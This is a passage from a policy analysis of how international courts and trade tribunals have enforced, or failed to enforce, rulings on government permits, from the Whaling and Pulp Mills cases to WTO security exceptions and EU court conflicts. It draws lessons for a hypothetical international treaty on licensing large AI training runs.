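The International Court of Justice can order a government to revoke its own permit, which none of the agencies in the previous section can do. In 2014 it ordered Japan to revoke its whaling permits. Japan complied, but two years later its fleet was hunting in the same waters under new permits.

### The order to revoke Japan's whaling permits

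Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government may give its nationals a special permit to kill whales for scientific research. The convention also allows the meat to be sold. Members agreed in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero, but those limits do not apply to research permits. Japan used this exemption for a programme called JARPA II, which from 2005 set annual Antarctic targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in May 2010, arguing that the programme was not really for research.

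Australia could sue only because both countries had made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, since the whaling convention does not send disputes to the Court. Japan tried to rely on a reservation in Australia's declaration, but the judges unanimously rejected this.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that a government has discretion to grant or refuse a whaling permit, but that its own opinion does not settle whether the whaling is for research. The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to Japan's stated aims. They declined to define scientific research or to rate the importance of those aims.

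Japan lost because of how it had designed and run its whaling programme. It had roughly doubled its target for minke whales, although the programme's aims overlapped heavily with those of an earlier one. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace some of the killing. In most years its fleet caught far fewer whales than planned, yet Japan kept the targets and maintained that the smaller catch could still produce meaningful results. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them on the programme's stated aims.

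Judges could use a similar test under an AI treaty that banned large training runs but let governments license exceptions for safety research. If Arcadia licensed its training run on that ground, the judges could ask why the research needed a model of that size and whether anyone had considered a smaller one, without having to judge the quality of the research.

The Court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke any existing permit for JARPA II and grant no more under that programme. Australia had also asked for an order against all future permits not for research. The Court saw no need for one because the convention already imposed that duty. The Court said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering new permits.

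*Top UN court orders Japan to end Antarctic whale hunt* (Hennop, 2014) reported that Japan's government promised to honour the ruling but did not rule out future programmes. The Antarctic season was ending, so revoking the current permit changed little. The ban on further permits had more effect, and Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season.

Japan then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, to kill 3,996 minke whales over 12 years, or 333 a year. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the case* answers the Court's criticisms. The new programme had a fixed length, a review after six years and an explanation of its sample size, and its planners had looked at ways to determine a whale's age without killing it. According to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction*, an expert panel reviewing the plan for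 the whaling commission, the treaty's governing body, still concluded that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales. The commission's scientists could only comment, because governments issue the permits. Japan resumed the hunt in the 2015–16 season.

By then Australia could no longer take the matter back to the same court. In a declaration of 6 October 2015, the Government of Japan (2015) excluded disputes about research on, or use of, "living resources of the sea" from the Court's jurisdiction. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan explained that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has its own procedures for such disputes. A state can use such a declaration to block future cases, but not to escape one that is already pending.

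According to the whaling commission's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place*, Japan killed 795 whales in the four Antarctic seasons between Australia's application and the judgment, and 1,337, all minkes, in the first four seasons of the new programme. The new permits allowed far fewer whales than the old ones, but Japan met its target every year under them. Under the old permits it had fallen well short, partly because protest ships obstructed its fleet. The judgment did protect fin and humpback whales, since the new programme did not take them. But the order applied to only one programme, and Japan remained free to license another.

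Japan left the whaling convention on 30 June 2019. The announcement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) blamed the commission's refusal to accommodate a sustainable whaling industry and did not mention the judgment. It said Japan would hunt whales commercially in its own waters and stop whaling in the Antarctic. Australian ministers said they were "extremely disappointed" by the withdrawal, although it ended the Antarctic hunt that Australia had sued over (Australian Government, *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling*, 2018).

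An order against one AI licence would be even easier to avoid. A developer could retrain the model slightly, give it a new name and apply again. To have a lasting effect, the order would have to cover every model with the same dangerous capability, and the judges would need a way to measure that capability.

### The pulp mill that stayed open

A 1975 treaty requires Argentina and Uruguay to consult each other about works that could harm the River Uruguay, which forms part of their border. The government planning the works must first inform a joint river commission. If the other government objects, the two must negotiate, and if they fail to agree, either can go to the International Court of Justice.

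Uruguay issued initial environmental authorisations for two pulp mills without first informing the commission. Argentina sued on 4 May 2006 and asked the Court to halt construction immediately. The Court refused in July. Uruguay had argued that it alone bore the risk of having to dismantle the mills if it lost. The Spanish backers of one mill abandoned it that September, as Maljean-Dubois and Richard recount. The Finnish company Botnia built the other, one of the largest in the world, which began production in November 2007, according to Payne (2010).

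In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. It found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river, because the evidence did not show that the mill had caused harm.

Argentina wanted the mill dismantled. The judges refused because the treaty forbade construction only during the negotiation period, after which Uruguay could build without Argentina's consent. Uruguay had started building too early, but the judges ruled that declaring it had broken the treaty was sufficient redress, and they awarded Argentina no compensation. Uruguay had to keep monitoring the mill, and both countries had to let the river commission do its work.

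In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard call the Court's separation of procedural from substantive duties artificial. A duty to consult is weaker if a government can ignore it and keep what it has built. But the treaty gave Argentina no veto, and ordering Uruguay to demolish a mill that met environmental requirements would have come close to creating one.

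If an AI treaty only required governments to notify each other before licensing a large training run, a breach would probably end the same way. The company would keep its model and the other governments would get a declaration. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring that a licence granted without notification be suspended until consultation ends.

### A trade ruling on delayed approvals

In the late 1990s the European Community stopped approving genetically modified crops and foods. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this as a political decision to wait for a stricter system of approval. Nobody formally adopted the decision. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, five member states, the European Commission or both kept applications from reaching a final decision.

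The United States, Canada and Argentina began proceedings against the European Community at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history by the US trade representative's office, covers the dispute from start to finish. The panel of trade experts that heard the case found that the Community had a moratorium on approving biotech products from June 1999 to August 2003, although European officials denied it. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delays" for 24 of the 27 products at issue, in breach of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. It also ruled against bans that individual member states had imposed on products the Community had already approved, because no adequate risk assessment supported the bans.

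The Europeans had to reach decisions but did not have to approve anything. The panel did not address whether modified crops were safe, and the European Union kept its right to assess their risks before approval, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The EU had already resumed approvals in 2004. After the compliance deadline passed in January 2008, the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later both sides agreed to suspend the arbitration. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban the growing of approved crops on their territory for reasons other than safety, and European farmers still grow very few of them.

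The case suggests a problem for an international AI body that takes months to decide. Under the WTO's agreement on services, a government that requires authorisation for a service it has opened to foreigners must decide on a complete application within a reasonable time. If Arcadia's regulator left a foreign developer's application unanswered while it waited for the international body, the developer's home state could bring a claim. Arcadia could invoke the agreement's exceptions for public safety and national security, but a treaty that expressly allowed the delay would protect it better.

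### Compensation for a refused quarry

The owners of Bilcon, an American company, planned a quarry and marine terminal at Whites Point in Nova Scotia. In 2007 a review panel appointed by the Canadian and provincial governments advised against the project, largely because it conflicted with the "core values" of the local community. Both governments then refused permission. The owners sought arbitration under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let investors from one member country bring claims against the government of another.

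In March 2015 two of the three arbitrators held that Canada had breached the agreement. Canadian law required the review panel to assess the project's likely environmental effects and whether the company could reduce them. The majority found that the panel had instead relied on a standard the company had no fair warning of, and that Canada had treated comparable projects better. The third arbitrator, Donald McRae, objected that a possible error of Canadian law belonged in a Canadian court. He feared that governments would become reluctant to give weight to what local people wanted.

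The owners claimed more than $400 million. In January 2019 the tribunal awarded them $7 million plus interest. They had not shown that a fair review would have ended in approval, so the tribunal compensated them only for losing the chance of getting the permit. It could not have given them the permit, because NAFTA allowed arbitrators to order only compensation or the return of property.

A similar claim could make it expensive for Arcadia to obey an international AI body. If Arcadia refused a licence because the body objected, a foreign developer might argue that the refusal was arbitrary or that local competitors had received better treatment. An AI treaty could bar such claims, at least between its members. The risk is smaller for the United States and China, which have the leading developers. They have no investment treaty with each other, and the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020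 ended this kind of arbitration between the United States and Canada for new investments.

### Fossil-fuel licences and the 2025 climate opinion

In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court answered unanimously in July 2025 that a government may be committing an internationally wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. The Court gave granting licences to explore for fossil fuels as one example of such a failure.

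This does not make every such licence unlawful. A state's duty of due diligence requires it to take the care that can reasonably be expected in its circumstances. A court would have to examine the licence together with the state's other measures. States can also be at fault for failing to regulate private companies.

Like other advisory opinions, this one is not binding. No government was a party, so the Court ordered none of them to do anything. But it described duties that it considered already binding under treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law. A government that ignores the opinion may still be breaking the law, and another court with jurisdiction could rule against it.

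The General Assembly could ask a similar question about AI, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The Court might advise that due diligence requires safety tests before a government licenses a model that could harm people abroad. That advice would extend existing law, since the Court has developed the duty to prevent cross-border harm mainly in environmental cases. Such an opinion would help opponents of a licence in national courts, but the licence would stay valid.

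The table gives the time from the first formal step in each case to the final decision.

| Case | Permit | Decision | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* | Research permits for Antarctic whaling | Japan must revoke them and grant no more under that programme | One season without a catch, then new permits until Japan left the convention | 3 years 10 months |
| *Pulp Mills* | Authorisation of a riverside mill | Uruguay breached its duties to inform and consult | The mill kept operating | Just under 4 years |
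| *EC-Biotech* | Approvals of genetically modified products | Europe must end undue delays | Approvals resumed, and the complainants settled or suspended retaliation | 3 years 6 months |
| *Bilcon v. Canada* | Permission for a quarry, refused | Canada must pay $7 million plus interest | No quarry | More than 10 years |
| Climate advisory opinion | Fossil-fuel licences in general | Granting them may breach international law | No order to any state | 2 years 4 months |

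### The Security Council and the Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice has no officials who can enforce its judgments. The winning state can turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, but the Council does not have to act.

Nicaragua tried to enforce a judgment against the United States through the Security Council in 1986. The International Court of Justice had held on 27 June that the United States broke international law by arming and training rebels against the Nicaraguan government and by laying mines in Nicaragua's ports. The United States had refused to take part in the later stages of the case and rejected the judgment. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance in July, and eleven did so again in October, when Nicaragua relied expressly on Article 94. Three members abstained each time, and the United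 States vetoed both drafts. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 for a resolution calling for compliance, but that resolution had no legal force. In 1991, after an election had brought a new government to power, Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation.

The UN Security Council has never ordered measures to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. If the Court ruled against the United States, China or an ally of either over an AI licence, Washington or Beijing could veto enforcement. If it ruled against a smaller state that neither protects, the Council could order chip exporters to stop supplying that state, but governments could agree on such an embargo without a court.

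### Trade retaliation and the seizure of assets

WTO rulings have a more practical sanction. If the losing government does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner may ask the WTO for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and the request succeeds unless every member opposes it. Arbitrators can limit the tariffs to match the value of the trade the winner has lost.

Retaliation has had mixed results. In 1999 the United States received permission to impose tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year because Europe banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe kept its ban, and ten years later the two sides agreed that it would import more beef from untreated cattle. The United States later dropped the tariffs. Congress gave way much faster over a meat-labelling law. In December 2015 arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion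 a year, and Congress repealed the law's main requirements within two weeks. The sums were larger, and a labelling rule also matters less to voters than a ban they believe protects their health.

A WTO panel can review an AI licensing decision only as an obstacle to trade. It could find that a refusal was unfair to a foreign developer, but it cannot make a state refuse a licence for a dangerous model.

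The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, has also had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. It needs three, and the United States blocked new appointments. The last member's term ended in November 2020. A panel's report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can delay it indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it after losing cases about its steel tariffs. The European Union, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

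Investors with an arbitration award can enforce it through national courts, without the help of any international organ. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. A separate treaty covers awards from the World Bank's arbitration centre and gives national courts even fewer grounds to refuse. An investor can then ask a court to seize the losing state's commercial property, although embassies, warships and usually central bank reserves are immune. Collecting can still take many years. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and it has not paid.

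This system works for orders to pay money, but hardly at all for orders about permits. The World Bank treaty requires courts to enforce only the "pecuniary obligations" in an award, meaning the money owed. A court in London or New York can order a transfer from a bank account, but it cannot issue or revoke an Arcadian licence.

### How often states comply

Researchers' estimates of compliance depend on what they count. In a 2004 book, the lawyer Constanze Schulte reviewed the judgments of the International Court of Justice since its foundation. She found only a handful of open refusals, including Iran's in the case over the American embassy hostages and the United States' in *Nicaragua*. States had a worse record with the Court's interim orders.

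In 2004, Colter Paulson examined 14 final judgments the Court had issued since 1987. He counted a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and made reasonable efforts in good faith to carry it out. By that standard, most states had substantially complied, although some took years. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, writing the same year, reported a lower compliance rate of roughly two-thirds for the Court's decisions.

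Bruce Wilson, who headed the WTO's legal affairs division, reviewed 109 WTO rulings adopted by March 2007. About nine in ten found a violation, and Wilson concluded that the losing governments had already complied in most of those cases. A case could count as compliance even if the government had kept the illegal measure for years before changing it, and the losing government owes nothing for that period.

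Whether Japan complied depends on how compliance is defined. Japan revoked its permits and granted no more under JARPA II, which is full compliance if only the order counts. If the test is whether Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic for doubtful research, it complied for one year.

The samples are also selective, because states often bring disputes that both sides want to settle, such as uncertain borders. Libya withdrew from the Aouzou Strip, monitored by UN observers, within four months after a 1994 judgment awarded it to Chad. Ginsburg and McAdams argue that a judgment can work without sanctions in such cases because it gives both sides the same border to accept, and both would be worse off if they kept fighting. Nigeria, however, took almost six years to hand over the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, after UN mediation and a further agreement.

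Governments have other reasons to obey. They want their opponents to respect the judgments they win, and a reputation for breaking agreements makes it harder to reach new ones. A judgment also strengthens officials who already wanted to change the policy, and lets ministers blame a court for an unpopular decision. These reasons are strongest when a government gives up fairly little by complying.

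In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway, and that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. If they are right, the general compliance rate is a poor guide to whether states would obey an AI body. A government told to stop its leading developer from training a model could lose billions of dollars and, in its own view, a military advantage. The closest comparison in the Court's history is *Nicaragua*, in which the United States thought its security was at stake and refused to comply.

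### Four-year cases and five-week training runs

*Whaling* took three years and ten months. A case of that length filed on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have ended on 30 September 2026. By then the United States had already restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 over its cyber capabilities and lifted the restriction, and a judgment about the original ChatGPT would have been mainly of historical interest. Even the climate opinion, the quickest decision in the table, took more than 20 times as long as the five weeks Arcadia's hypothetical training run would take.

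Tribunals can act much faster through provisional measures. At the International Court of Justice, the state asking for them must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction and that the rights it claims are plausible. It must also show an urgent risk of irreparable harm to those rights.

The Court's fastest order came in the *LaGrand* case. Germany applied on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German whom the police had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The next day, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. American government lawyers said such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed him that evening. Lawyers had disputed for decades whether these orders, called provisional measures, were binding. In June 2001 the Court held that they are and that the United States had breached this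 one.

Since *LaGrand*, a state that ignores an interim order breaks international law, but some states have done so anyway. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, less than three weeks after the Court had ordered the United States to prevent it. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations there, and Russia continued them. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 94 lets the Security Council enforce interim orders, because the article's second paragraph refers only to judgments.

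A state seeking provisional measures against the imminent release of a model's weights would have a strong argument that the harm was irreparable, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Stopping a training run would be harder, because the company could still lock away or delete the finished model. Argentina failed in 2006 partly because it could not show that building the mills, as opposed to running them, threatened imminent harm to the river. A state objecting to a foreign model would also have to prove how dangerous the model was, even though the developer and its government would hold most of the test results.

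Judges may also prefer a milder order. In the *MOX Plant* dispute of 2001, Ireland asked an international tribunal to suspend Britain's authorisation of a nuclear fuel plant, and the tribunal instead ordered the two countries to consult and exchange information. For an AI model, an order to share test results or keep the weights secure would burden the developer little, and a government might obey it. A ban on release until judgment could keep the model off the market for four years and destroy most of its commercial value, even if the developer's government won.

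Provisional measures therefore solve part of the timing problem, and only for states that have accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction and have a regulator with the legal power to act at once. A treaty could solve more of it by setting deadlines for the final judgment too. When the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is asked to order the release of a ship detained by a foreign state, it must hold a hearing within 15 days of receiving the application and give judgment within 14 days after the hearing. The judges decide only whether the state must release the ship in return for a financial guarantee, which is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe. A tribunal could rule on an AI licence about as quickly if the treaty gave it an equally narrow question, such as whether the regulator had carried out the required tests before granting the licence.

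## Who decides where an international body's power ends

A tribunal with short deadlines is useful only if the state accepts the tribunal's jurisdiction. Suppose the international AI body orders Arcadia to suspend the licence for its training run, and Arcadia replies that the model is for its army and that the treaty covers only civilian models. If Arcadia has the final say on whether the treaty applies, it can escape any order by calling the model military, but if the body does, it can expand its powers at Arcadia's expense.

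### How a court rules on its own jurisdiction

Competence-competence is a court's power to decide whether it has jurisdiction over a case. Under Article 36(6) of its Statute, the International Court of Justice decides any dispute about its own jurisdiction.

A government facing a claim can object to the Court hearing the case within three months of receiving the other side's first full written argument. The Court then stops work on the main dispute and hears both governments on the objection. It may end the case, let it continue, or leave the objection until the final judgment if it overlaps too much with the main dispute. The ruling binds the objecting government because its state accepted the Statute when it joined the United Nations. However, the judges can decide only whether the state consented to be judged in this kind of case, and they must dismiss the claim if they find that it did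 not.

If an international court couldn't rule on its own jurisdiction, any government could end a case by denying that it had consented. Guatemala made a similar argument after Liechtenstein sued it at the International Court of Justice in December 1951. Guatemala's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction expired a few weeks later, and it claimed that the judges could no longer rule even on its objection to jurisdiction. The Court unanimously rejected this claim in 1953.

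Judges who can decide the limits of their own jurisdiction often rule that a case falls outside it. In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case that the Marshall Islands had brought against Britain over nuclear disarmament, finding that no dispute existed between the two countries when the case began. The judges split eight to eight, and the president cast the deciding vote.

### Which permanent members accept the Court's jurisdiction

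Britain is still the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database lists none from Russia or the United States, and China does not appear in the United Nations list. France withdrew its declaration in January 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one. In 1972 the People's Republic of China rejected the declaration the Nationalist government had made in 1946.

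Britain also limited its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction the year after the Marshall Islands case, excluding all disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented and took part. It could add the same reservation for frontier AI, which would leave the Court without general jurisdiction over any permanent member's AI licences.

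Governments can accept the Court's jurisdiction as narrowly as they like. Canada has reserved the right to change its reservations with immediate effect, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. In June 2023, Iran accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about the immunity of states and their property, and sued Canada on that subject the next day. A government could likewise accept jurisdiction only for disputes about an AI treaty.

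Some governments have tried to keep the decision for themselves. When the United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded domestic matters and reserved the right to determine which matters were domestic. France had a similar reservation when it sued Norway on behalf of French bondholders. Since a state can rely on its opponent's reservations, Norway invoked the French one, and in 1957 the Court dismissed the case. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht wrote separately that such a reservation contradicts Article 36(6), because a state that decides for itself whether it must appear has accepted no obligation. The majority did not rule on this, as neither government had raised it.

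### The United States and China in court

On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States told the UN that its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect. In 1946 it had promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. The Court ruled in November 1984 that the notice period applied to this change too, and that it could hear the case. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether.

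The judges did respect another American reservation, which kept them from applying the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties to the dispute, so they relied on customary law, which also prohibits the use of force. A government whose reservation excludes an AI treaty could likewise still face a claim under customary law, but customary law has almost no rules about AI.

The United States reacted to *Avena* in a more limited way. In March 2005, less than a year after the judgment, it withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. It stayed in the consular convention, so American police must still tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulates. But if the police fail to do so, no country can bring a new case against the United States under the protocol. A government could leave an AI treaty's court in the same way and remain bound by the treaty's limits on training.

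China has joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sends many disputes to compulsory arbitration. In 2006 it used the convention's opt-outs to exclude disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. When the Philippines began an arbitration over the South China Sea in January 2013, China refused to take part and gave up its right to choose one of the five arbitrators.

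China argued in a public position paper that the real dispute concerned sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration. The arbitrators treated the paper as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on it. Under the convention, a state's absence does not stop a case, but the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction. In October 2015 they found that they had jurisdiction over seven of the fifteen claims, and they left the question open for most of the others until their final decision. In July 2016 they ruled mainly for the Philippines. China called the award null and void and kept the artificial islands it had built.

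The arbitrators applied the military opt-out to a standoff around a Philippine warship at Second Thomas Shoal and declined to judge it. But they ruled on China's construction at Mischief Reef, because Chinese officials had repeatedly described its purpose as civilian. A government that has promoted an AI model as a commercial product might have similar difficulty claiming later that the model is military.

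### Could any frontier model be a security matter?

Trade agreements let governments break the ordinary rules to protect their security. Under Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials or the supply of arms and military goods, or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The WTO's agreement on services has a similar exception. Leading AI models can help find software flaws, analyse intelligence and plan military operations, so a government could claim in good faith that almost any of them affects its security.

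A WTO panel first interpreted the exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019). Since January 2016 Russia had prevented Ukraine from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across the Ukraine-Russia border. Russia asked the panel to note that it had invoked the exception and go no further. The panel refused, holding that the exception was "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted in IELP Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019).

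The panel read "which it considers" as letting the government decide whether an action is necessary, while judges decide whether a war or emergency exists. Ordinary political or economic disagreements do not count as an emergency. The government must also identify its security interests in good faith, and the action must have a plausible connection to them.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. It is unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*. Because Russia had nothing to comply with, the panel could claim the power to review security decisions without finding out whether a government would obey an adverse ruling.

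The United States still objected, and one of its diplomats told other members that the ruling was "unpersuasive", according to Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*. In December 2022 other panels rejected American security claims over tariffs on steel and aluminium and over a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be marked as Chinese. The United States kept these rulings from becoming binding by appealing them to the vacant Appellate Body.

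In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), the United States asked WTO members to settle the meaning of the security exception with an authoritative interpretation. Under the text printed in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would determine whether its action was necessary and whether one of the required situations existed. A panel could only record that the member had invoked the exception. Three-quarters of the members would have to approve the interpretation, which looks unlikely. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the United States as largely alone in its position, although Russia argued much the same in 2019.

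There is a serious argument for the American view. Elected governments are responsible for defence and often rely on intelligence they cannot show to foreign judges. If a trade panel told a nuclear power it had misjudged a threat, the ruling would probably be ignored, which could weaken respect for the panel's other decisions. But if governments decide everything, there is no purpose in the exception listing three situations. In 1975, Sweden used the exception to restrict shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

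The wording of an exception can determine whether a state or a court decides if it applies. In *Nicaragua*, the United States relied on a friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The International Court of Justice compared this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which covers action a state "considers necessary". It concluded that, because the treaty lacked the word "considers", judges could decide what was necessary, and it rejected the American defence.

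A treaty clause that lets a state judge its own security interests still leaves a court some control. A treaty between France and Djibouti let either country refuse legal assistance if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. France refused to hand over a judge's file, and Djibouti sued. In 2008 the International Court of Justice held that France still had to act in good faith, and found that it had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons for refusing. A duty to give reasons would be a modest check on AI licensing decisions, but it would make a false security claim harder to maintain.

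### When agencies exceed their mandates

International organisations have only the powers their member states gave them and those they need to do their work. Most have no court to review whether they have exceeded those powers (ultra vires review). In a 1962 advisory opinion on the cost of peacekeeping, the International Court of Justice said that each UN organ must, in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction.

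In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law. A specialised UN agency may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. In July 1996 the Court voted eleven to three not to answer, because the WHO's mandate covers the health effects of nuclear weapons, and those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful. The Court left questions of war and disarmament to the UN's political organs. On the same day, it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

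An AI body with a mandate for technical safety could face the same problem if it ruled on military use. Its founders would need to state in the mandate that it covers military use, because a court might not infer such a sensitive power from a general duty to make AI safe. The opinion also suggests that existing technical agencies, such as the UN's telecommunications agency, would struggle to take on AI licensing without an amendment to their founding treaties.

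Governments may also cite a wider political dispute to try to stop an agency from deciding a case within its mandate. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in June 2017. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which can decide disputes about the aviation treaties. The four governments replied that they were responding to Qatar's support for terrorism, which Qatar denied, and that an aviation body could not judge such a dispute.

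The Council rejected their objection in June 2018, and they appealed to the International Court of Justice. In July 2020 the Court held by fifteen votes to one that the Council could hear the complaint. The Court reasoned that closing airspace raised a question under the aviation treaties even though it was part of a wider conflict, and that the governments' defence did not change this. By the same reasoning, Arcadia could not block a complaint about the size of a training run by saying that the run was part of a military rivalry, because the body could rule on the treaty's limit without judging the rivalry.

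Courts have occasionally found that an agency broke its own founding treaty. In 1959 members of the maritime agency denied Liberia and Panama seats on a safety committee, even though the treaty reserved eight seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that the committee was unlawful, and the agency replaced it the following year. Some designs for an AI council would reserve seats for the most advanced countries, which could lead to the same kind of dispute over how to rank countries.

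### Rival courts in Europe

A court may also protect its own authority by rejecting another international body's. Ireland took the *MOX Plant* dispute with Britain to arbitration under the law of the sea convention. Both countries were then members of the European Union, whose treaties forbid members to take disputes about EU law to any outside tribunal. The European Community had also joined the convention, which made the relevant provisions part of EU law. The EU Court of Justice held in *Commission v Ireland* (C-459/03, May 2006) that Ireland had broken the rule. The arbitrators had already suspended proceedings to await the ruling, and Ireland later withdrew its claim.

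If the EU and its member states all joined an AI treaty, France might be unable to challenge a German licence before the treaty's tribunal, because the EU Court would insist on hearing the dispute itself where EU law covered the subject. This would prevent two courts from giving EU states conflicting answers, but countries outside the EU might complain that EU states had exempted themselves from a procedure that bound everyone else.

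The EU Court has also reviewed measures that carry out Security Council decisions. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Community froze his assets without telling him the evidence or giving him a hearing. In *Kadi* (C-402/05 P), decided in September 2008, the EU Court annulled the European regulation as it applied to him. It required European authorities to respect fundamental rights when carrying out the Security Council's decision, but did not claim to annul the decision itself.

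Kadi had a strong case, because he had lost control of his property and no court was reviewing the accusation. The argument against him is that Security Council decisions take priority over UN members' other treaty obligations. If every region applied its own standards, a suspect could move money to a region that had blocked the sanctions. The European Commission relisted Kadi within three months, and he sued again. By the time he won the final appeal in July 2013, the Security Council had appointed an ombudsperson to review listings and had removed his name.

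A European developer could use the same argument if the Union withdrew its licence on the instructions of an international AI body. Judges would expect the Union to give reasons and some evidence, and to let the developer reply. If the body had relied on classified tests that its members would not disclose, a court could overturn the withdrawal even if the model was dangerous.

### The German and Polish constitutional courts

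National constitutional courts have made similar claims against the EU. From 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) bought large amounts of government bonds to raise inflation. German critics argued that the bank had moved from monetary policy, which the EU controls, into economic policy, which remains mainly with member states. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first asked for the view of the EU Court, which upheld the programme in December 2018.

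On 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled seven to one that the ECB had exceeded its powers. They refused to follow the EU Court because they considered its review too superficial to be a reasonable reading of the treaties. They found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and the wider economy. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate.

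In the compromise that followed, the ECB released documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the central bank went on buying bonds. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 but dropped them that December, after the government promised to respect EU law and the authority of the EU Court. The government could not promise how German judges would rule in future, because they are independent of it.

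The Polish dispute concerned the independence of judges. In July 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the EU Court's interim orders on Polish courts. On 7 October, in a case brought by the prime minister (K 3/21), it ruled that parts of the EU treaties, as the EU Court had interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. Advocate General Dean Spielmann, an adviser to the EU Court, later called this an "unprecedented revolt" (IEU Monitoring's *EU Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-448/23* (2025)).

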